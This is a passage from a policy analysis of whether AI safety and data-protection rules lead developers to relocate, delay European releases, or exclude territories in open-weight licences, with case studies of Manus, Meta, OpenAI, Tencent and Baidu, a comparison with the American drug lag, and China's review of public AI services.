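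The legal argument is weakest on IEEPA, which requires a threat from abroad, and an American company that is unhappy at home is not obviously one. Redwood replies that the government has interpreted this requirement broadly, and that powerful AI outside American control would probably qualify. Courts have recently ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the act, but Redwood argues that tariffs are different because they are taxes rather than outright bans. That distinction is reasonable, though a judge might not accept it. Even a company with a good case could lose months in court while its competitors kept training.

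### Which objections survive

The Trump administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which seems to count against Redwood's prediction, because a government determined to keep AI at home might have been expected to forbid them. Redwood answers that chip exports leave the profits, jobs and tax revenue in the United States, and that the government can restrict exports again later but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This is mostly convincing, but the export policy also shows that a company with enough influence can get the rules relaxed. It is therefore less certain that the president would block a move than that he could.

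Using data centres already built abroad wouldn't free a developer from American control either, at least for now. A developer that rented from an American cloud company in Europe or the Gulf would still depend on a company that the American government can give orders to. Redwood concedes that it has no good estimates of where each developer's computing is located.

The objection about gradual change is stronger. A developer could keep its existing sites and build more of its new ones abroad. Suppose it has 10% of its computing outside the United States, doubles its total every year and puts 40% of each year's additions abroad. After two years, almost a third of its computing would be abroad, even though it hadn't moved any chips. The Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States, but the government has since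 withdrawn it.

Redwood expects a gradual departure to provoke a backlash as well. It probably would if a company announced that it was leaving, but a backlash is less likely if the company only signs leases in several friendly countries, as American companies already do with their government's approval. That company would still be American, though, and would have to follow American rules.

Redwood's argument also leaves out a more modest option, in which a developer moves its legal seat to Canada but still rents chips in Texas and sells to Americans. The American government would still have influence over it, but a company that only wanted cheaper compliance might not care. The better reason to doubt this plan is that the state laws would still apply to the company's American sales.

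Redwood concludes that developers can't use the threat of relocation to bargain. This is persuasive for bargaining with the federal government. A state, however, has no export controls to stop a company from moving to another state, and it stands to lose jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California was worth something to the state because the company could have moved them.

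### The proposal to attract Anthropic

The dispute over Pentagon contracts led some Europeans to suggest that Anthropic should move to Europe. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had said he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from working with the Pentagon or its contractors. Leicht, writing in March 2026, thought these Europeans were mistaking a frontier developer for an ordinary software company, which mainly needs good engineers and a pleasant city for them to live in.

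In his view, such a developer also depends on very large amounts of capital and on computing capacity that is available soon. Anthropic was counting on a 2.2-gigawatt Amazon campus and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had got no further than a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's planned sites would not operate before 2028. Anthropic would have fallen years behind its American rivals even if European governments had started building for it at once.

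The second obstacle to a move was Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Leicht argued that moving would have forced the company to win over investors again and list on an exchange with less capital, probably after OpenAI had listed. Anthropic listed its shares in the United States that autumn.

Leicht agrees with Redwood that the government could cut off a developer that left. He adds that a public European offer would have harmed Anthropic. Officials knew that Anthropic couldn't accept, so the offer would have given the company no bargaining power, and Anthropic would have had to reject it loudly to avoid further punishment.

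He recommends a slower approach, in which allied countries persuade American developers to put a sizeable minority of their computing and business in those countries. Their governments could offer long-term contracts, investment from pension funds, quick permits for data centres and low corporate taxes. He would keep the American government informed and let it limit what technology the developers could transfer.

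None of these offers involves lighter safety testing. Some Europeans even thought Anthropic might come because it shared their concern about safety. The regulatory changes he wants concern other laws, so a country could follow his advice and keep its testing rules. His proposal is also the best developed version of the gradual shift that Redwood's argument doesn't fully rule out.

### Manus moves to Singapore

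Manus, a well-known AI company, did change countries, though it doesn't build frontier models. It sells an AI agent that runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China and had about 120 employees there. In mid-2025, Butterfly Effect set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands and moved its headquarters to Singapore. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026), it transferred only 40 core engineers and laid off the rest.

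Accounts differ on why Manus left China. Internet Governance Project (2026) emphasises access to American models and American rules that restrict investment in Chinese technology companies. According to Malay Mail (2025), the California investment firm Benchmark had led a $75 million funding round in Manus, and the US Treasury was reportedly reviewing whether those rules covered the investment.

A source close to Manus told Zhang (2025) that the company's failure to get advanced Nvidia chips had slowed its work and pushed it abroad. Manus denied this and said it didn't need such chips because it doesn't develop large language models. The denial is plausible for such a company, but Manus had a reason to make it, since American officials had been investigating whether Chinese companies used Singapore to get around export controls. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*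 instead cites reports that Manus mainly wanted to reduce its exposure to tighter Chinese regulation and political risk.

None of these accounts gives safety testing as the reason. The investment rules depend on a company's links to China, so Manus could hope to escape them by moving. Moving would not free a frontier developer from the main safety laws if it kept its customers.

The move also didn't free Manus from the Chinese government. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the two companies to cancel the deal, and it reportedly prevented two of the founders from leaving the country. Fortune (2026) compares Manus with TikTok and the clothing company Shein, which also set up in Singapore without solving their political problems abroad. But RSIS (2026), a paper from a Singapore school of international studies, distinguishes Manus from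 Shein because an AI company's sensitive asset is its research capacity, including its engineers and their knowledge, and a government may be less willing to let that go than an online shop.

In June 2026 Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that by August it was separating from Meta to operate independently again. Manus raised more than $500 million in October while still based in Singapore, where its two founders had appeared at a product launch in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. The company was also building teams to make products for the Chinese market.

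Manus kept its new headquarters but lost the sale to Meta. The case supports Redwood's view that a government can find ways to control a company that tries to leave, even after its head office has moved. It is weaker evidence about what the American government would do, because the two countries have different laws and courts. Manus also had much less to move than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it had no frontier model of its own.

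### Founding the next company elsewhere

A rule that can't make an established developer move might still influence where new developers start. A founder has no data centre leases to end, no model weights to export and no promise to a state's attorney general. If several researchers leave a San Francisco company and start another in London, the American government has no company relocation to block, though it could still limit the new company's access to chips.

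The state laws give founders little reason to start a company elsewhere, because the heavier duties begin only after a company has staff and customers that are hard to move. The EU's full duties can reach a much younger company, so the AI Act could discourage new European developers even if no existing ones leave.

Mistral is a partial counterexample. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in Paris in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. But they already worked in Paris, so their choice is weak evidence of what founders would do if they could as easily start in California.

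Surveys that ask founders whether a law might make them leave provide the same kind of evidence as Kwon's letter, because the answers don't commit anyone to anything. The answers deserve even less weight if a group that opposes the law paid for the survey. Recording where experienced researchers start companies before and after a law takes effect, and comparing them with founders in fields the law doesn't cover, would be more informative. Investors would complicate even that comparison, because they influence where a young company settles. KrASIA notes that Manus's move brought it closer to its American backers, for whom a Chinese headquarters could be a problem regardless of safety rules.

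## Models released late or not at all in Europe

Developers can withhold a model from Europe without moving their offices or training sites. They have done this dozens of times, so there is much better evidence on withholding than on relocation. The largest count, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

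### How often developers held models back

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases. They seem to have counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to roughly 68. A model that Meta held back from both would therefore count twice. On that reading, developers delayed or skipped about 9% of 750 possible launches, 375 in each market.

The percentages are a poor guide to how much Europeans missed, because they count a minor update and a new flagship equally. The researchers therefore also checked who had to wait for the best model of the day, as ranked by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. British users never had to wait. People in the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in its web app. That is longer than the seven weeks a leading model has typically stayed in first place since then. But Anthropic opened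 the API in the EU and the United States on the same day, so EU companies could build the model into their products from the start.

Of the four companies, Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, which raises the group's average. If Meta made a fifth of the 375 releases, for example, the other three together held back only about 7% of theirs in the EU.

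The rate of late releases has fallen over time. GovAI found no late public releases in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026, except for models that developers offered only to selected organisations or withdrew because of American export controls. It offers two explanations for the fall. Developers had grown from research groups into businesses with proper legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If the changes at developers explain the fall, they should also cope well with the next European law, but if clearer rules explain it, a new law could bring the delays back until regulators have clarified that one too.

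The count of zero is hard to reconcile with Meta's launch of Muse Spark. In April 2026 Meta put the model on the Meta AI app and website in the United States first and planned to add other countries later, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. The count may exclude gradual launches like this one. If so, it would also leave out other short delays, and the true rate would be somewhat higher.

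### What caused the delays

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The summary places the other three in neither group. Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. They warned that enforcement of the Act could still create barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

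The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. A developer that trains on web pages or social media posts inevitably collects personal data. It can ask each person for consent, or claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data, in which case people have a right to object. The regulation doesn't mention language models, so developers could not be sure which uses regulators would accept. The fine for a serious violation can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act's 3% for general-purpose models.

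Models that work with images, sound or live video faced more barriers than text models. This makes sense if data protection is the cause, since faces and voices identify people more directly than most text does.

Britain kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU, but fewer model releases were delayed there. GovAI's researchers think this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied.

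The researchers describe these causes as tentative. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay, and GovAI did not put the report through formal peer review. Those sources probably include companies' own statements, and a company has more to gain by blaming a regulator than by admitting that its product wasn't ready. Relying on such statements would make regulation look more important than it was. Still, the error would have to be large to change the main result. If the researchers were wrong about a quarter of the 56 cases they attributed to regulation, it would still be the main cause of 42 of the 68, or 62%.

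The comparison with the United States could also miss some effects of European law. If a developer delayed a launch everywhere until its lawyers had cleared the model for Europe, or dropped a feature worldwide because of European law, the model would reach Europe and the United States at the same time and would not count as late.

The finding about the AI Act is the weakest because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

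### Meta's assistant and the Irish regulator

According to Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request* (2025), Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in 2023 and an initially text-only version in Europe in March 2025. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives the delay as 18 months. Meta blamed a regulator for the last nine months, but the dates fit that explanation poorly.

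In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and gave users a form to object. From 22 May it sent more than two billion notifications about the plan. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed 11 complaints with national regulators, and on 14 June Meta paused the training.

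The regulator and Meta described the delay differently. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the Data Protection Commission welcomed "the decision by Meta". Writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) said the company was disappointed by the regulator's "request" for a delay. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company will often comply with a request from an authority that could fine it billions.

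Fratta also wrote that the pause prevented Meta from launching the assistant in Europe, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". noyb (2024) replied that Meta could launch whenever it liked if it asked people for consent. The group's chair, Max Schrems, compared Meta's announcement to "collective punishment" of a continent because some Europeans had insisted on their rights. The GDPR does permit training with valid consent. But Meta would probably have had much less data to train on, because far fewer people would have opted in than would have failed to opt out.

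The later dates are stronger evidence against Meta's explanation, because Meta could evidently offer an assistant without training on Europeans' posts. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the assistant's launch in six European languages in March 2025. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta planned to start training on Europeans' posts on 27 May, two months after the launch.

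Regulation probably caused part of the wait, though less directly than Meta claimed. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board published an opinion, at Ireland's request, on how the GDPR applies to training and deploying AI models. Before then, even an assistant trained without European posts carried a legal risk, because its training data would still have included personal data from elsewhere on the web.

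Europeans gained some privacy protections from the delay. By May 2025 Meta had improved its objection form, given users longer notice, and added steps to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. Whether these measures were worth a nine-month wait depends on how much people valued Meta's assistant when several competitors were already available in Europe.

### A model withheld to put pressure on the EU?

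In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU. The model could handle images, video and sound as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The problem was again the GDPR rather than the AI Act. Meta planned to release a larger text-only model in the EU and to offer the multimodal one in Britain. A Meta representative told Axios that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law.

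Meta was also lobbying for changes to that law. DIGIT quotes a joint statement in which Meta and Spotify used the withheld model as an example of what Europeans would lose. Meta then signed an open letter with Spotify and Ericsson that complained of "inconsistent regulatory decision making", according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*.

Davies (2024), in *Why OpenAI’s Voice Mode, Meta’s Llama and Apple’s AI won’t be coming*, interviewed two outside experts about decisions to withhold AI products from Europe. Bill Echikson of the Center for European Policy Analysis thought that companies mainly feared breaking unclear rules, but that withholding products could also pressure lawmakers. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations called withholding "a great tactic" for companies that want the EU to simplify or remove obligations. He also expected the companies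 to return before long because the European market is lucrative.

Meta gave its Llama models away, so it lost little European revenue by withholding one. Under the withholding rule described earlier, even a small expected fine could outweigh that lost revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models and would have lost much more, which may partly explain why Meta's rate in the GovAI data is so high.

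Meta would have had reason to release the model in Britain if it was worried about EU regulators and found the British regulator easier to deal with, or if it wanted to embarrass the EU. It probably had both reasons. Meta's lobbying doesn't prove that it invented the legal risk, and the company did release the text model, for which the risk was lower.

### OpenAI's voice mode

In early October 2024 OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT, in Britain but not in the EU. Press reports attributed this to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. As Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out, that ban covers only workplaces and schools, so its connection to a general voice assistant was unclear. The ban also did not take effect until February 2025. Davies suggested the GDPR as another possible reason.

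On 22 October OpenAI announced that it would release the feature across the EU, although the law had not changed in those few weeks. OpenAI's lawyers may have needed more time to conclude that the feature was legal, in which case regulation did delay the release, but only very briefly. A researcher who relied on press reports from early October would have attributed the delay to the wrong law, or at least to one that could not have required it.

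Reports of late launches in Europe often fail to distinguish between different laws. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora and Apple's AI features among products delayed by Europe's "stringent legal landscape". Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that could have required it to open its phones to rival services. Sora was also unavailable in Britain, which has no AI Act. The two delays are therefore poor evidence that safety rules keep products out of Europe.

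Even careful accounts differ on why Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU two months late, in July 2023. Davies attributes the delay to the GDPR and notes that Google first consulted the Irish regulator. Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* reports that Google was worried about legal liability if the chatbot spread false information. It adds that people still remembered Italy's suspension of ChatGPT that spring.

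### What Italians did without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it trained on and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

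Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the sudden block to measure how people respond to losing a service. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days to cancel out anything that affected programmers everywhere. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches for ways around internet blocks increased in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

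The halving of output is a doubtful measure of ChatGPT's value because the service was only four months old and many programmers had not yet made it part of their work. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that after the block, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced slightly more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people looked for ways around the block is more convincing than any single figure for lost output.

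Individuals can get round a regional block fairly easily, but they then use the service without local protections. In April 2023, an Italian who reached ChatGPT through a connection in another country did not get the privacy options that OpenAI was preparing for Italy. A bank or hospital can hardly ask its staff to disguise their location to use a blocked service, so a long delay would affect businesses more than individuals.

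When only one developer withholds a model, businesses can usually buy a competitor's instead, which limits the damage. They would lose more if every leading developer withheld its models at once. According to the European Commission, experts consulted by the EU's AI Office described models behind the frontier as "an imperfect substitute" for the leading ones and asked for more legal certainty about training data.

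The Italian case is better evidence about the effects of withdrawing a tool than of launching one late. Withdrawal makes users change how they work. A late launch does not, and people who have never had the tool may not notice what they are missing.

### Since the AI Act became enforceable

Companies received the AI Office's first requests for information in August 2026. More than 30 of them had not published the training data summary that the Act requires for every general-purpose model.

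The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for these summaries and found 39, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It thought another 20 models should have had one, leaving out older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. The lab gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Several developers had published theirs on pages that were hard to find, and none listed the individual websites they had collected data from. The grades are the lab's own judgement, and a court might accept a less detailed summary than the lab wants.

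OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers accept that OpenAI may not need a separate one for Sol if Sol is based on Luna. Among Chinese developers, they found a summary only from MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had also released models recently.

These developers made their models available in Europe without following the rule. In the Act's first year, they could not be fined for ignoring a duty. A company can now be fined just for ignoring the AI Office's request or giving a misleading answer. Most developers will find it cheapest to write the summary, which requires no new tests or changes to the model. A Chinese company with few European customers might prefer to leave Europe, since the maximum fine depends on its worldwide turnover.

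The safety duties could cause longer delays, because a developer may have to finish an evaluation or add a safeguard before releasing a model. Any such delays should follow a different pattern from those GovAI linked to data protection.

| | If data protection is the cause | If the AI Act's safety duties are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the API | May be on time, as with Claude 3 Opus | Late, because the duties apply to the model itself |
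| Release in Britain | Often late too | On time, because Britain has no equivalent law |
| Models most affected | Those that handle images, sound and video | The most capable ones, even if they handle only text |
| Product most affected | Consumer apps | Apps and API alike |

Britain is a useful comparison because it shares the EU's approach to data protection but not the AI Act. If EU releases fell further behind British ones after August 2026, and developers delayed API access too, the Act would be the most likely explanation. If the gap stayed the same, that would suggest enforcement had made little difference.

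No one appears to have published such a comparison yet for the models released since August, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and there are still too few of them to detect anything but a very large effect. GovAI found that about one in nine releases from 2018 to 2026 came late to the EU. At that rate, some releases would be late even if the Act changed nothing, so two or three late launches this autumn would not be good evidence that the Act causes delays.

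Other changes to European law could complicate the comparison. In summer 2026, Markeviciute reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering making data protection rules easier for AI developers, while the EU was also reviewing copyright rules. Easier data rules could shorten release delays while safety enforcement lengthened them.

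### The drug lag

Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, was willing to accept some delay. She told CEPA that a new technology might arrive in Europe a month or two, or even half a year, later than elsewhere, "but we want to be sure" that it does people good. Americans had a similar argument about delays to new medicines from the 1960s onwards, and economists and doctors tried to measure the harm those delays caused.

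Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The new law required companies to prove that each new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

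In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted about 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962 and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He blamed the new law for nearly all of the fall. The same year William Wardell, a specialist in drug research, published a comparison of nine areas of medicine in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. When both countries got a drug, Britain usually had it first, and the American delay became known as the drug lag. Of the drugs available in only one of the two countries, nearly four times as many were available in Britain as in the United States.

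Critics disputed both the cause and the harm. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. Some of the missing drugs would not have helped patients. When the FDA reviewed products it had approved before 1962, it found that 1,051 of 3,443 did not work.

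Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), they calculated how many new drugs companies produced per dollar of research. Over the 1960s, this number fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the law roughly halved it, and other causes account for the rest of the fall. But Britain began reviewing new drugs in 1964, under a voluntary scheme, so the comparison is between a strict system and a milder one. GovAI's comparison of the EU with Britain has the same limitation.

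The drug lag is an imperfect guide to delays in AI. The FDA had to approve each drug, whereas no European official has to approve a model. The American law also led companies to develop fewer drugs, because the United States was their largest market. A European rule is less likely to stop an American company from building a model that it can sell at home.

Delays also take up more of a model's useful life than a drug's. A drug that arrives two years late may still be the best treatment for another decade, but a model that late is obsolete. Claude 3 Opus's 71-day delay would have been trivial for a medicine, but it covered much of the time when the model was most valuable.

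Delaying a model's release in one market works better against harms to the model's own users, such as a chatbot revealing their personal data, than against harms to other people. Americans who could not buy the drug thalidomide were safe from it. But keeping a model that can be used for sophisticated hacking out of the EU would not protect a hospital in Lyon, because a criminal elsewhere could use it to attack the hospital.

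The drug lag eventually reversed, although Congress kept the requirement to prove that drugs work. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that, among new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, nearly two-thirds of those approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. By then the FDA had more reviewers and had agreed to deadlines. The EU could also shorten delays without weakening its rules if its regulators answered developers' questions sooner, as British regulators seem to have done under almost the same data protection law.

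## Open-weight releases and licences that exclude territories

A developer can't keep published weights out of a country, but it can decline to license them there. A model's licence sets out what people may do with the weights, and some licences exclude whole territories. A student in Lyon can download a model in minutes even if its licence excludes France.

### What the licences forbid

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has used the broadest exclusion. In its licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates three-dimensional objects, Tencent (2025) states that the agreement "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Using or copying the model counts as accepting the terms. They also forbid using or displaying the model's output in those places, so a studio in Texas could not lawfully use the model to make artwork and then sell it in Paris. Tencent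 attached the same exclusion to HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and Tencent (2025) repeated it for Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025.

Meta's exclusion is narrower. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, which included the multimodal models it had said it would withhold from the EU. Under its usage policy, individuals who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there get no rights to those models, but people there may use products that contain them. A New York company can therefore build an app on one of the models and sell it in France, but a French company may not build the same app. Meta kept this clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it applied to every Llama 4 model because they can all handle images.

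Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, may have excluded the same three territories as Tencent from ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, but reports about its licence differ. Baidu published the model's weights on 5 November 2026, according to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*. The base model lacks the training after pre-training that makes a model useful as an assistant. Baidu released a version with that training, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the base model has separate terms, but IT之家's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* reports that Baidu used Apache 2.0 for both.

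| Models | Whom or what the licence excludes | Products built on the model | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Hunyuan 3D 2.0 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 | All use in the EU, the UK and South Korea | Excluded there too | None in the clause |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 (multimodal models) and Llama 4 | People living in the EU and companies based there | Allowed in the EU if the company that builds them is based elsewhere | Unpredictable European regulation |
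| Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Accounts conflict | Accounts conflict | None reported |
| Tencent's Hy3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 | Nobody | Allowed everywhere | Not applicable |

The AI Act cannot fully explain which territories Tencent excluded. Britain has no equivalent law, and South Korea's parliament passed its own AI law about three weeks after Tencent released HunyuanVideo, though Tencent may have anticipated it. Strict data protection laws are a plausible common reason for excluding the EU, Britain and South Korea, but Switzerland and Brazil also have such laws, and Tencent did not exclude them.

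The Act's safety duties explain Meta's choice even less well. In July 2024 Meta let Europeans download Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold for the full duties. Two months later it withheld multimodal models with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters from them. A company worried about those duties would have withheld the large model first. Data protection is a better explanation, since the withheld models process photographs.

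### Tencent drops its restriction

Tencent has since removed the territorial limits from its main language model, Hy3. It released a preview with geographical restrictions in April 2026 and the full version under Apache 2.0 in July. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the restrictions had hindered the model's adoption. Tencent said the new licence was meant to let developers worldwide use the model. Writing from the EU, the user ilintar thanked the company for listening to feedback in *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, a post on the model's Hugging Face page.

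Tencent opened the Hy3 licence a month before the AI Office could begin to fine providers. The legal risk of releasing a model in Europe was rising at the time, so lower risk is unlikely to explain the change. A new design doesn't explain it either, because the model had the same architecture as the preview. Tencent probably wanted more people to use Hy3.

The restriction put Tencent at a disadvantage, because a business in Milan that couldn't use the Hy3 preview could use a competitor's model for free. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Alibaba released Qwen3 that April under Apache 2.0, and Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT* gives the same licence for the ERNIE 4.5 models. European law applied to these companies as much as to Tencent, and they evidently judged the risk acceptable.

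### Whether an exclusion avoids the AI Act

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility for a model in the EU only by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use there, including use inside other companies' products. If a company sells a product containing the model in the EU anyway, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines.

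Tencent's clause seems to meet this test, because it covers all use in the EU as well as the model's output. Meta's probably fails, because it allows American companies to sell Europeans products that contain the model, and so does not exclude the model from products for the EU market. If a regulator applied the guidelines strictly, Meta would still count as the provider, even though it had withheld its models from European developers. It would have until August 2027 to comply, as with other older models.

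The duties would be very hard for the downstream company to meet. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a design app built on Hunyuan Image 3.0. As the provider, it would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and write technical documentation for a model it did not train. It would also be using the model without Tencent's permission. A hobbyist who makes pictures with the model at home also lacks permission, but she has no provider duties because she isn't putting anything on the market.

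A regulator could still argue that Tencent had released the model in Europe. The guidelines give a public download site as an example of placing a model on the market, and Tencent uploads its weights to sites that Europeans can reach. If thousands of Europeans downloaded a model and Tencent did nothing, the clause might look like a formality. Tencent's best reply is that the guidelines require a clear exclusion but do not require the developer to block downloads, though no court has decided the point.

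If Baidu did exclude Europe from its base model, the exclusion probably lasted less than three weeks in practice. The Commission treats a developer's later training of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so Baidu also put the underlying model on the EU market when it published the Preview weights for everyone on 24 November. European developers could also start from the Preview, which has the same architecture and more training.

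### The exemption for open models

The AI Act has lighter rules for open models, but a developer whose licence excludes Europe doesn't qualify for them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Article 53 then exempts the developer from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. A foreign developer that qualifies doesn't need a representative in the EU either. All qualifying developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

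The exemption ends where a model counts as one of the most capable, normally at 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb gives a language model's training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 280 billion parameters, of which only 14 billion are active, and Baidu trained the base model on 33.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a quarter of the threshold. The same method gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Later training adds to these figures, but it would have to more than triple them before the full duties applied. So the developers of some very good open models have only the two remaining duties.

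According to the guidelines, a licence is not open enough if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it makes large companies apply for a separate licence. A developer may require credit and set proportionate limits on dangerous uses. A licence that gives Europeans no rights can hardly qualify. Meta's licence would fail even without its exclusion of Europeans, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

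A developer that excludes Europe is therefore taking a risk. It has no duties if regulators accept the exclusion, but if they don't, it has all the basic duties instead of two. Suppose the two duties cost $100,000 and the whole set costs $400,000 (both figures are hypothetical). Excluding Europe then saves money only if the chance that regulators accept it is above 75%, even before counting the users the developer loses. An exclusion makes more sense for models above 10²⁵ operations, because they have no exemption to lose, but HunyuanVideo and Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which exclude Europe, are far from the largest models.

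### China's review of public AI services

China also requires developers to pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public, but open weights fall largely outside this requirement. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model but don't offer it to the public there.

A company first tests its service against a technical standard if the service could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes any general chatbot. The 2024 version requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. A national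 standard replaced this version in November 2025.

The company then sends its results, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials there test the service themselves and pass the application to the national office, which makes the final decision and publishes a list of approved services. A company that builds an app on an approved model follows a shorter local procedure.

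Applicants have commonly reported waiting several months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, more than five months later. But the rules took effect only on 15 August, so Baidu may have needed much of that time to finish the product. By the end of 2024 the regulator had approved 302 services, 238 of them that year. The 2024 figure is more than ten times the number of evaluations the American testing centre does in a year, but the Chinese tests are much shallower. They mostly check for politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise illegal answers, which takes less work than finding out whether a model can break into a network.

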